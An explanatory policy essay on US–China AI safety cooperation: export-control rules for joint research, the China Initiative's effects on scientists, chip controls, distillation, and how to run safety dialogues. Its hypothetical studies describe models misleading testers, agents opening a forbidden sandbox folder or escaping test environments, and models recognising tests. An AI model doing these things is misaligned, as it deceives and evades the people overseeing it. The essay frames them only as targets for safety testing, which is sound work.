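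Most of this was still a proposal when the public comment period closed on 15 November, and the ministries don't appear to have published a final list since. The headline *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) made the restrictions sound final. But one part took effect at once. Anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register and name the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. Registration isn't a licence. The requirement applies when a Chinese owner transfers a technology to someone abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. Exporters must judge whether their technology is on the list.

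*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Developers evidently think they need to register when they publish new weights, but researchers who download those weights afterwards are using technology that is already public.

Hacking is the difficult subject for safety researchers because testing whether a model can attack a computer network requires software that looks for flaws, and AI tools of that kind are on the draft list. The ministry cited misuse by non-state actors as a reason for controlling malicious code. A Chinese university that wants to send an unpublished hacking test to an American partner should ask the ministry first.

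### A joint evaluation, step by step

Suppose an American and a Chinese university want to measure how often an open-weight model misleads its testers. They choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot has already published. Neither university is on a restricted list, no military agency is funding the work, and the universities plan to publish the whole method.

| Step | American side | Chinese side |
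|---|---|---|
| Sign an agreement | Free, but the university should screen the partner's name and disclose the project to its funders | The university's own approval |
| Download and test the model | Free | Free |
| Write the test code together | Free as fundamental research | Free, because an ordinary test for deception isn't on the draft list |
| Exchange scores | Free | Free if they contain no personal or important data |
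| Visit each other | Visa needed | Visa for the American; employer's permission for the Chinese scientist |
| Pay the Chinese team | Funder's approval needed for federal money | University's approval; a filing if a foreign non-profit pays |
| Send the Chinese team advanced AI chips | Licence needed | No Chinese export permit, since these are imports |
| Publish the method and code | Free | Free |
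| Present the paper at NeurIPS | Free | Free, but the paper earns less official credit |

The partners can finish the research without a permit if each pays its own costs, uses its own computers and meets the other online. Their agreement should state that both are free to publish everything, because the American exemption depends on that freedom. They should also keep a record of what they exchange, in case a funder asks for it.

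Small changes to the plan would change the answers. If the Chinese partner were on the entity list, the Americans could send it a draft paper intended for publication but would probably need a licence to send code they meant to keep private. If it were an SDN, American law would bar nearly all of the work. If the team replaced Kimi with a model Moonshot hadn't released, the Chinese side would have to register before sending the weights abroad, and might need a licence once the new list takes effect.

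A study of hacking would need more care in both countries. American rules cover some software for breaking into computers, unless it has been published. Under the Chinese draft, a tool that finds flaws would need a licence, but this would be automatic for joint research that uses foreign resources. A tool that writes and alters malicious code could not leave China at all. The partners could reduce the problem by building separate tests and comparing only the totals.

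A biological version would be the hardest. The team could safely exchange scores on how well a model answers questions about pathogens. But questions the Chinese partner wrote from its own unpublished laboratory work might count as pathogen technology, which the draft would bar from export. The American side would get no federal money for any related experiment in China that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

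### Britain and the European Union

British and EU export controls also cover technical knowledge sent abroad by email, and exempt information in the public domain. Their exemption for "basic scientific research" is narrower than the American research exemption, because it covers only work aimed mainly at new knowledge and not at a practical goal. A test meant to help companies deploy a model safely might not be exempt until the researchers publish it. But the EU has no general equivalent of the deemed export, so a professor in Paris can usually discuss controlled technology with a Chinese colleague in the same building.

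British rules focus more on screening people than on screening conversations. Chinese citizens need a security clearance, called an ATAS certificate, before they can get a visa to study or do research in certain sensitive subjects there. The government also runs a team that academics can consult about proposed partnerships. A similar service would help many American professors.

The EU leaves most decisions to its member states and universities. In 2024, EU governments recommended that both assess the risks of each partnership without singling out a country. The EU sets firmer limits on its own funding. Its main research programme, Horizon Europe, excludes Chinese organisations from "innovation actions", the projects closest to a marketable product.

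Holding a meeting in Europe doesn't solve the visa problem either. Chinese researchers submitted the most papers to the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Bremen, Germany, in August 2026, but visa trouble kept many of these researchers away, according to 雷峰网's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局* (2026).

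## What do restrictions gain, and what do they cost?

American investigations of scientists with Chinese ties reduced the impact of those scientists' research and frightened many people the United States wanted to keep. Nobody has measured how much theft the investigations prevented. Export controls on chips have raised Chinese developers' costs and probably preserved part of the American lead in AI. That lead seems to be only months long, and it improves safety only if American companies use the time to work on safety.

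### The investigations of scientists

In August 2018, the NIH asked American universities to look for undisclosed foreign support. Three months later, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. By July 2021, the NIH investigations had reached at least 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases involved money or activities in China, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024). The Justice Department openly investigated about 150 academics and charged about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). In its best-known academic case, agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department retired the programme's name in early 2022.

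To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues compared 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 who had published with people in other foreign countries but not China. They measured how much each group changed after 2018, so anything that affected both groups equally cancels out. The scientists with Chinese co-authors published about 2% fewer biomedical papers than expected, and citations to all their work fell by 10.5%. The fall in citations could mean that the work got worse or that others became less willing to cite it.

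The damage spread well beyond the people under investigation, to most universities, including those with no publicised case. Scientists who lost Chinese partners didn't replace them with partners elsewhere. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Some said the work was still allowed, but any mistake in reporting it might bring intense scrutiny. The pandemic probably disrupted work with China more than work with other countries, but the decline began in 2019.

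Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, found a similar pattern in research money. They matched 6,926 American scientists who had often published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar ones who had worked only with other foreigners. The first group later received 17.5% less federal funding a year. By the end of 2021, 92% of them were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. Many changed their research topics, which helped limit the loss in less sensitive fields but not in sensitive ones such as nanotechnology. Changing topics also gave little protection to junior scientists or those of Asian descent.

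Some scientists stopped applying for grants, so agencies may not have refused all of that money. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. Most of those avoiding grants feared being held legally liable for a mistake on a form. Of all respondents, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country, though 89% still wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. The team warns that the sample wasn't random and that the answers probably exaggerate the harm.

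*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) finds that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8–11%, and that they became 10% more likely to stop publishing. Many of the effects began around 2016, before the main policies, so the China Initiative can't explain all of them. The effects also extended to people the policies were unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility caused much of the damage, in which case closing the China Initiative won't be enough to undo it.

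Evidence on the harm to Chinese science is mixed. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?*, compared researchers in China who had worked closely with Americans to those who had worked closely with Europeans. After 2018, citations fell by 13% for the group with American ties relative to the group with European ties. Flynn and colleagues studied researchers in China who had relied on American science and found little or no decline in output. Both results can be true, because a scientist who loses an American co-author can still read American papers.

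The benefits are much harder to measure. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, saw "scant evidence" that the illegal activity the China Initiative uncovered justified the harm the program did. Scientific journals have an interest in open exchange, though, and a count of convictions misses any theft that the fear of prosecution deterred. The NIH also found real failures to disclose foreign support. But no study has put a figure on what the investigations protected, so the case for them depends mostly on assumption, while there are data to support the case against them.

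### Fewer joint papers

Joint research between the United States and China has shrunk since the late 2010s. In 74 critical technologies, it peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, an analysis by the Australian think tank ASPI. Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in these fields in 2016, and that share has since fallen to slightly more than a quarter. The United States is still China's largest partner, but Pakistan and Saudi Arabia have moved up quickly.

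AI followed a similar course. Joint American and Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1% in 2021, according to Stanford figures in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who studied 1.4 million AI publications, describe a "strategic bifurcation" into separate networks since 2022.

The pandemic doesn't explain the whole decline. Clarivate, a company that tracks scientific publishing, found that China's joint work with Britain, Germany and Australia dipped in 2021–2022 and then recovered, while its work with the United States did not recover.

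It is less clear whether the restrictions reduced the collaboration governments most wanted to prevent. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, found that the share of Chinese papers with any foreign co-author has fallen in every field since 2018. It fell by only 3–6 percentage points in fields with obvious military uses, such as computer science and engineering, but by 8–24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. The use of security-related words also fell in Chinese computer science papers while it rose in papers worldwide. Wagner concludes that scientists kept their most valuable partnerships and described them more carefully.

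However, those figures cover partners from every country, so a Chinese engineer who replaced an American partner with a Saudi one would not count as a loss. The paper is a draft that makes no causal claim, and it says China's output grew by 54% when, by its own numbers, output more than doubled. Studies of Americans suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues found that departures from research were concentrated in fields such as engineering and computing.

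The United States has more to lose from cutting contact with Chinese researchers now that Chinese science has grown. China produced 31% of the world's science and engineering articles in 2024 and the United States 12%, according to NCSES's *Discovery* (2026), a report of official American statistics. *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, published by the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours diplomatic restraint, says that contact also lets Americans see what a rival can do.

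### Where AI researchers go

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were already in the United States have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 of them who had papers at the NeurIPS conference in 2019. Six years later, 87 still worked at American institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. The number who left understates what China gained, since the ten include Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI.

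The larger worry for Washington is that fewer newcomers will arrive. Chinese institutions employed 11% of the top researchers sampled at NeurIPS in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes after 2016. Some would have stayed at home anyway, because China's universities and companies have improved. The team tried to allow for this by comparing ethnically Chinese students with similar groups. Many of those who didn't come to America went to other English-speaking countries, which suggests that China's growing appeal wasn't the only reason.

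Prominent Chinese scientists have continued to leave American posts for China, with more than a dozen doing so in 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a Stanford summary of a 2026 working paper, reports that returning scientists also improve their local collaborators' work, which was about 15% higher in quality, measured by citations, three years later. But returns were already rising steeply before the China Initiative began in 2018. Xie and colleagues found that returns accelerated only moderately afterward, and describe the number who have returned as very small compared with the number who stayed.

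### The case for controlling chips

Supporters of chip controls make a different argument from the prosecutors. They accept that the two countries share some dangers, and want to change Beijing's reasons for negotiating. Chris McGuire gives the fullest version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

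The argument is that Beijing worries more about falling behind than about terrorists using AI, so it uses safety talks to ask for chips. As long as it thinks it can catch up, it won't accept limits that would slow it down, and nobody could verify such limits. But if the American lead were wide and growing, Chinese leaders would fear American AI and accept limits on themselves in return for even modest limits on the United States.

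McGuire therefore recommends a dialogue limited to safety, combined with "maximum pressure" through tighter export controls. The two alternatives are to let China catch up and hope that it behaves well, or to wait for an AI disaster that frightens both governments into cooperating, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did with the United States and the Soviet Union.

A lead could also help safety directly. A developer that is two years ahead can delay a dangerous model for six months and still be first, while one that is two months ahead can't. But export controls don't make a company delay, and it may spend the extra time on a more powerful model.

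### How large is the lead?

McGuire estimated the American lead at eight months and thought tighter controls could extend it to 18 or 24, but gave no calculation for that forecast. Other measures also suggest a lead of months, including the British estimate of how far open models trail at hacking. In March 2026, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, a popular public ranking, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The gap could still be larger on hard tasks.

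The gap between the two countries is clearer in computing power. McGuire expected China to produce about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American companies. Fudan University reports that Chinese chips made up more than 41% of AI chip shipments within China in 2025. Both figures can be right, because export controls shrink the Chinese market and leave local suppliers with a bigger share of it. Anyone who looks only at market share will overestimate how close China is to replacing American chips.

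Chinese companies can also get around the controls by renting American chips in foreign data centres or buying smuggled ones. American prosecutors broke up a $160 million smuggling network in December 2025 and announced a $2.5 billion case the following March. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, changed his mind and told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers with the company's chips are probably being smuggled into China, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Supporters of controls can therefore argue that strict controls have never been fairly tested.

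### Does pressure bring Beijing to the table?

The evidence from 2026 partly supports the argument. China returned to official talks, and Bessent said that Washington could hold them because "we are in the lead". But China agreed to talk without maximum pressure, since Washington was easing some controls at the time. During the May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best.

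China has since accepted a dialogue and an incident channel, which fits the pessimistic half better because neither slows its AI development. McGuire predicted that China would be reluctant to agree to limits that would.

The H200 sales also showed that a threat to withhold chips becomes less useful when the other government is already preparing to do without them. Washington wanted 25% of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials worried about tampering. By late May, Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Trump said China had chosen not to buy them because "they want to develop their own".

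### The case against controlling chips

*The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Sun, 2026) explains why controls could speed up self-reliance. When American chips are scarce, Chinese developers use more Chinese ones, which local governments subsidise. One Beijing development zone pays 40% of a company's computing costs if the company uses Chinese chips and 30% if it doesn't. Engineers then build their systems around those chips, so the company becomes more dependent on the state and harder to move. To keep earning state support, the company needs better models, and it copies American ones where it can. Washington responds with tighter controls, and the cycle repeats.

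The cycle would break if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models, and Sun accepts that this hasn't happened. Sun also concedes that controls have raised Chinese costs, slowed some transfers and preserved part of the American lead. China subsidised its own industries long before the chip controls, so the controls probably sped up an existing policy. Self-reliance would also make a future agreement harder to check, since inspectors could count chips more easily if both countries could see the supply chain.

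Chinese critics put more weight on mistrust. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, written for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Xiao (2026) argues that treating every AI advance as a gain for one side and a loss for the other makes safety cooperation hardest when it matters most. As AI systems become more autonomous, a government may not be able to tell a malfunction from an attack, and a suspicious government is more likely to assume an attack. The danger is plausible, though Xiao gives no example of controls ending a safety exchange.

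In another sign of mistrust, Chinese officials began discussing their own AI export controls soon after Washington restricted Anthropic's models. The wider dialogue survived, so controls have made cooperation harder but have not prevented it.

In Shanghai, Graylin and colleagues heard the fear that a shortage of chips leads developers to cut corners on safety tests. The fear is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. There seem to be no published figures on how much computing power Chinese developers use for safety, or on whether the controls reduced it. Moonshot filtered its training data despite the controls, and a company with more chips might simply train a larger model. Offering developers computing time that they could use only for safety tests would address this concern better than relaxing the controls generally.

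### Distillation

A company can also narrow the gap without buying any advanced chips. In distillation, it sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is legal in itself, and developers often use it to make small versions of their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

In a memorandum before the May summit, the White House accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have formed a coalition against the practice. In September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

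The two sides disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended it in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official said that Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody outside the companies can settle this, because they can't tell from a finished model how much of its ability came from another model's answers.

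Distillation weakens the case for relying on chip controls. If a follower can cheaply train a model on the leader's answers, the leader keeps its advantage only until it offers its own model to the public. But the follower still needs a stronger model to learn from, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. It can also make misuse harder to detect, because the copy may gain a dangerous skill without the monitoring that the original developer uses.

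### What models of races say

Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study when competitors cut corners. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team can sacrifice safety to go faster, and the winner's level of safety is the probability that its system causes no disaster. If there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is, the leader's level of safety works out as:

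safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Enmity runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster. One unit of lead is the amount a team gains by giving up all safety. The formula supports both sides of the debate, because a larger lead and lower enmity both make the winner safer. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, safety is 0.5. When controls raise enmity to 1, safety rises to 0.6 if they also increase the lead to 0.6, but falls to 0.45 if they increase the lead only to 0.45.

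In the model, teams that know more about each other's capabilities can take greater risks, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut corners. Sharing a safety method is therefore different from revealing how far ahead one is.

Sharing safety methods can lower the risk for everyone, because a disaster in one country may harm the other. But it can also tempt a rival to take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman similarly suggested in 1975 that drivers with better safety equipment drive less carefully.

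This example uses invented numbers. A rival can work carefully, with a 40% chance of winning the race and a 1% risk of disaster, or hurry, with a 60% chance and a 4% risk. It values winning at 100 points and counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000, so its score for each option is 100 times the chance of winning minus 1,000 times the risk of disaster. The other side then shares a method that reduces the risk of both options.

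| Risk removed by the method | Score if careful | Score if hurried | Rival's choice | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 20 | Careful | 1% |
| 20% | 32 | 28 | Careful | 0.8% |
| 50% | 35 | 40 | Hurried | 2% |
| 75% | 37.5 | 50 | Hurried | 1% |
| 90% | 39 | 56 | Hurried | 0.4% |

If the shared method removes less than a third of the risk, the rival stays careful and everyone is safer. If it removes between a third and three quarters, the rival hurries and the risk is higher than if nobody had shared anything. If it removes more than three quarters, even a hurried rival is safer than a careful one was without the method. Even then, the country that shared it may regret doing so, because its rival is now more likely to win.

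Suppose chip controls cut the rival's chance of winning if it hurries from 60% to 50%. With a method that removes half the risk, hurrying now scores 30 and working carefully scores 35, so the rival stays careful and the risk falls to 0.5%. Here the controls make sharing the method safer. But if they also convince the rival that losing would be intolerable, so it values winning at 160 points instead of 100, hurrying scores 60 and working carefully scores 59, and the risk goes back up to 2%.

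Nobody knows the real numbers, but the example shows that negotiators should also ask for a limit on speed that each side can check, such as testing before release. If both sides agree to it, a rival can't use the extra safety to move faster.

### Which restrictions and exchanges fit together

Chip controls are compatible with exchanges that need no advanced chips, such as incident warnings or a common format for test results. Xiao wants more expert dialogues, better channels for reporting incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI. Nearly all of this would fit within McGuire's proposed safety-only dialogue, though the two disagree about controls.

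McGuire and Fudan University would clash over whether the talks should cover export controls. McGuire would leave them out, whereas Fudan calls chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of sincerity. Trade officials run the official talks, so keeping export controls separate from safety will take deliberate effort.

Defences against distillation conflict with joint testing of closed models. A safety tester sends a model thousands of questions and saves the answers, as does someone trying to distil it. An American company that blocks Chinese users will also block Chinese testers unless it approves specific testers by name. Testing open-weight models avoids the problem.

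Disclosure rules can coexist with almost any open research if the government lets researchers correct honest mistakes instead of prosecuting them. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 84% of those avoiding federal grants feared liability for mistakes on forms. The government would lose very little by clearly promising not to prosecute such mistakes, and the promise wouldn't protect anyone who deliberately hid a Chinese salary.

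Broad restrictions on people are the hardest to reconcile with the purpose of chip controls, because a Chinese researcher who gives up on working in the US and joins a laboratory in Beijing shortens the lead that those controls are meant to protect. About 47% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 earned their first degrees in China, and Sun argues that attracting them would constrain China in a way that no further chip restriction can. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, warns of "capacity erosion rather than strategic gain". The US could still screen applicants for military ties and recruit the rest.

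## How can an outsider engage well?

An outsider who wants to work with Chinese researchers on safety should first choose one specific change to seek, then find the people in China who could make it, and only then plan a meeting. Most published advice on running such meetings comes from organisers' experience and Cold War history. Nobody seems to have compared dialogues run in different ways to see which worked better.

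The most detailed guide is *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), from the think tank IAPS. It covers private meetings, mainly of technical experts, about misaligned AI systems. Guest and colleagues hope that such meetings will help participants make better decisions at home and prepare the way for agreements between countries. They draw on three kinds of evidence:

- three earlier efforts: the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, a 1975 meeting at Asilomar in California on the safety of altered DNA, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that began in 2019;
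- two handbooks by experienced organisers of private diplomacy, mostly about resolving violent conflicts;
- their own knowledge of AI policy, though they had limited experience of safety dialogues.

Chinese scientists played little part in Pugwash, and most people at Asilomar worked in the United States or allied countries. The guide also came out in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting, so it couldn't draw on that series. Organisers should treat the guide as a list of decisions to make, with reasons for and against each.

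### What change, and who could make it?

An organiser who wants one Chinese laboratory to publish how often its AI agents break out of a test environment knows whom to invite and can check later whether the laboratory did it. "Persuade China to take AI safety seriously" is a poor goal because no particular person could carry it out.

Both sides also need to know the goal in advance. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass calls the official talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. Hass has worked on China inside the American government and spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want official delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

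Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* maps the Chinese bodies that hold power over AI. Sheehan was writing about government talks and calls parts of the map informed speculation. The middle column below mostly follows this map, and the last column suggests people a private group could reach more easily.

| Change sought | Who could make it | Whom to approach |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests for AI models | Cyberspace Administration of China | Scientists in TC260's AI safety working group |
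| Industry standards and certification | Industry ministry | CAICT |
| What leaders hear about AI's long-term direction | Science ministry | Senior scientists who advise it |
| AI policy across ministries | National Development and Reform Commission | CnAISDA, which Sheehan heard is under the commission |
| One laboratory's own testing | The laboratory's director | The researchers who run its tests |

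Sheehan notes that the people best placed to talk to Americans often lack power, and that powerful people often don't have the experience or desire to talk to them. Guest and colleagues, following the diplomacy handbooks, recommend inviting people who are well connected but will look beyond official positions. In China, those qualities can conflict because someone close to officials may be less free to speak. A working scientist who also sits on an official committee is a good compromise.

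Organisers should tell everyone how much influence each participant has. Guest and colleagues warn that trust may otherwise suffer when a participant's employer does the opposite of what the participant said.

### Channel, host and funder

ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* suggests that Washington ask experts which safety efforts would be less successful without the Chinese government's involvement. Private organisers can ask the same question to decide whether to work through governments. For example, an incident hotline needs both governments, but two laboratories can compare a test on their own.

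Experienced people disagree about how much official approval matters. Kyle Chan of Brookings told an audience in October 2026 that a "green light from the top in China" matters a lot, according to China Daily. R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, stresses that private talks let people explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by a recent graduate, argues that research cooperation has lasted because it doesn't need political sponsorship. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue supports this, since it has held twelve rounds with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. But Chinese participants usually need at least their employer's consent, so even a private dialogue depends on some official tolerance.

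Guest and colleagues recommend neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, with easy visas and time for meals and excursions. They base this on one practitioner's handbook and the visa problems that kept some scientists away from Pugwash. Xiao Qian, who represents the Tsinghua side of the dialogue with Brookings, also favours meeting in third countries or online (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao, 2026). Some dialogues do meet in third countries, such as one in Thailand (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, DefenseScoop, 2024), but the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, held two off-the-record dialogues inside China in October 2025.

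Organisers also disagree about whether to invite other countries. Guest and colleagues lean towards inviting them, because a wider group makes the meeting look less like a contest between two powers. But they found that, apart from China and the United States, India was the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that was not a clear American ally. A wider group can therefore seem stacked against China. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has stayed bilateral, while IDAIS invites scientists from many countries.

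The guide recommends funding from foundations that have no strong party ties and aren't known for being especially hostile or friendly to either country. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because it took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman whom Americans saw as biased towards communism. Organisers should also disclose their funders to lower the risk of a backlash in China.

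### Protecting Chinese participants

Chinese participants may risk more than their hosts by attending, and travel has become harder for them. Nusca's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026) reported in May that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. By late September, Bloomberg had reported that the rule also covered the spouses and children of some executives. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes new exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security.

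These controls weaken the usual case for meeting in a neutral country. A university scientist may still be able to fly to Singapore, but a company engineer may find it easier to attend a meeting in Shanghai or join online. Chinese rules in force since July 2026 also restrict sending technical staff abroad in some cases, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. The organiser's legal checks should therefore cover people as well as data.

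Xiao wants experts to be able to disagree openly without facing political, regulatory or reputational consequences or losing the chance to travel later. No foreign organiser can promise that, but organisers can send the agenda early enough for participants to get permission, let them decline without giving a reason, and avoid pressing them to criticise their government. Guest and colleagues think hiding participants' identities from governments is neither possible nor desirable. Everyone should therefore assume that both governments will know who came.

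### Language and regional knowledge

Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English, but choosing only the most fluent would exclude some useful people. Guest and colleagues recommend using translators who understand machine learning, and a glossary of terms whose meanings differ subtly between the two languages. They cite a Chinese–American glossary on nuclear security that seems to have helped cooperation. Brookings and Tsinghua published one for AI in 2024 and updated it in January 2026. China Focus calls it the most tangible output of their dialogue, but says there is no mechanism for incorporating its definitions into American standards.

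An organiser needs help from someone who knows Chinese institutions when choosing participants, well before hiring translators. That person can tell whether an impressive title carries any authority, and can ask whether a speaker who says *anquan* is talking about accidents, attacks or control of content.

A good chair also corrects each side's picture of the other. One of the handbooks describes two groups that each thought their own side's politics were messy and the other's were orderly. Each waited for the other to act first until the chair pointed this out. Americans and Chinese could easily make the same mistake.

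### What to say and what to publish

Guest and colleagues warn that a safety dialogue can make people more excited about powerful AI. They have repeatedly seen people respond to warnings by wanting their own group to build it faster. They recommend focusing on accidents and saying little about military uses, because discussing those encourages each side to think about winning. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue instead discusses national security directly. That makes sense for former officials, but software engineers probably have little to gain from it.

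Participants could also leak technical ideas. The guide recommends a written rule against sharing unpublished methods that would speed up AI development. According to the guide, the added risk is small because researchers who want to share such ideas can already publish them. Choosing a low-risk topic also helps.

Most organisers use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Pugwash's organisers thought confidentiality was essential to frank discussion. By contrast, Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had made its recommendations more legitimate. It is less clear whether to publish attendees' names, and Guest and colleagues suggest naming only the people who would benefit.

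A confidential discussion can still produce a public text. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of an off-the-record dialogue and lists the delegates. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports Zhang Ya-Qin's claim that many governments, including China's, have used IDAIS's signed statements as references for policy. His claim is weak evidence of influence because he helped found IDAIS and names no particular policy.

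Either side may use a meeting for publicity. A photograph of a famous foreign scientist beside an official can suggest support for policies that nobody discussed. The hosts should agree on the wording of any announcement before anyone travels, and each participant should be able to refuse to appear in it.

Participants can also lose influence at home, where critics may accuse them of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared such attacks. Guest and colleagues recommend making clear that participants speak only for themselves and inviting people with both hawkish and dovish views.

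American organisers could defend private dialogues by arguing that both countries benefit from better tests. This is safer than defending them as "intelligence, not concession", in the words of China Focus. That phrase may persuade Congress, but it could endanger the Chinese participants if their own security officials take it literally.

### Advice for researchers, funders and companies

A single researcher rarely needs to organise a dialogue. Writing to one Chinese colleague about a published test and offering to help repeat it takes little effort and may achieve more. Sheehan thinks technical exchanges can improve safety practices without binding either side, and suggests studying how to contain AI agents and how to test models that recognise when they are being tested. Researchers should tell their employer about the work. They should also decide beforehand whom they would tell if a colleague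 revealed a dangerous plan. The scientists He Jiankui confided in had not done this.

Non-profit groups and funders should expect to pay for several meetings. Hass says that progress in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has been "very jagged": some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then things suddenly improved. Funders should also pay for translation and for someone to follow up between meetings. Guest and colleagues advise inviting some of the same participants to each meeting, because people who know each other trust each other more, while also adding new ones. They also want participants to help shape the results. If a funder arrives with a finished declaration, participants will probably sign it out of politeness and do little work on it.

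Among outsiders, an AI company has the most useful experience and the most to lose. Guest and Williams warn that some employees may deliberately reveal sensitive abilities in the hope of building trust, so the company should give employees a list of what they may discuss. Sending safety testers is less risky than sending the people who build the company's next model. Siddiqui and colleagues advise industry groups either to include Chinese companies in existing discussions or to set up separate discussions.

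### Example: a workshop on testing AI agents

This hypothetical two-day workshop on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, illustrates the advice. Its goal is for at least four laboratories, two of them Chinese, to run the same test within a year and report the results in the same way. A Chinese and an American university host it together in Singapore. A foundation pays for it and says so publicly. Of the 20 participants, eight work in China, eight in the United States and four in Singapore or India. Company engineers who can't travel may join online if their employers agree.

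Two months before they meet, each team runs a harmless test on the same open-weight model. The model, acting as an agent, has to repair a program in a sealed test environment without opening a forbidden folder. One team might find that the agent opens the folder in 4 of 100 attempts, and another might find that it does so in 19. At the meeting, they try to find out why their results differ.

| Time | Session | Expected result |
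|---|---|---|
| Day 1, morning | Agree on the goal and the meaning of key terms in both languages | A list of terms still in dispute |
| Day 1, afternoon | Compare the teams' instructions, tools and scores | Likely reasons for the different scores |
| Day 1, evening | Dinner without speeches | Participants get to know each other |
| Day 2, morning | Small groups on building sandboxes and on models that recognise tests | A one-page draft from each group |
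| Day 2, afternoon | Combine the drafts and plan the next tests | An agreed text, with names and dates for follow-up |

Everyone accepts these ground rules before travelling:

- Participants speak for themselves, and nobody reveals who said what.
- Teams use open-weight models and published methods, and nobody describes an unfixed security flaw.
- Participants choose whether their names appear in public.
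- Nobody records the sessions, and photographs need the consent of everyone in them.
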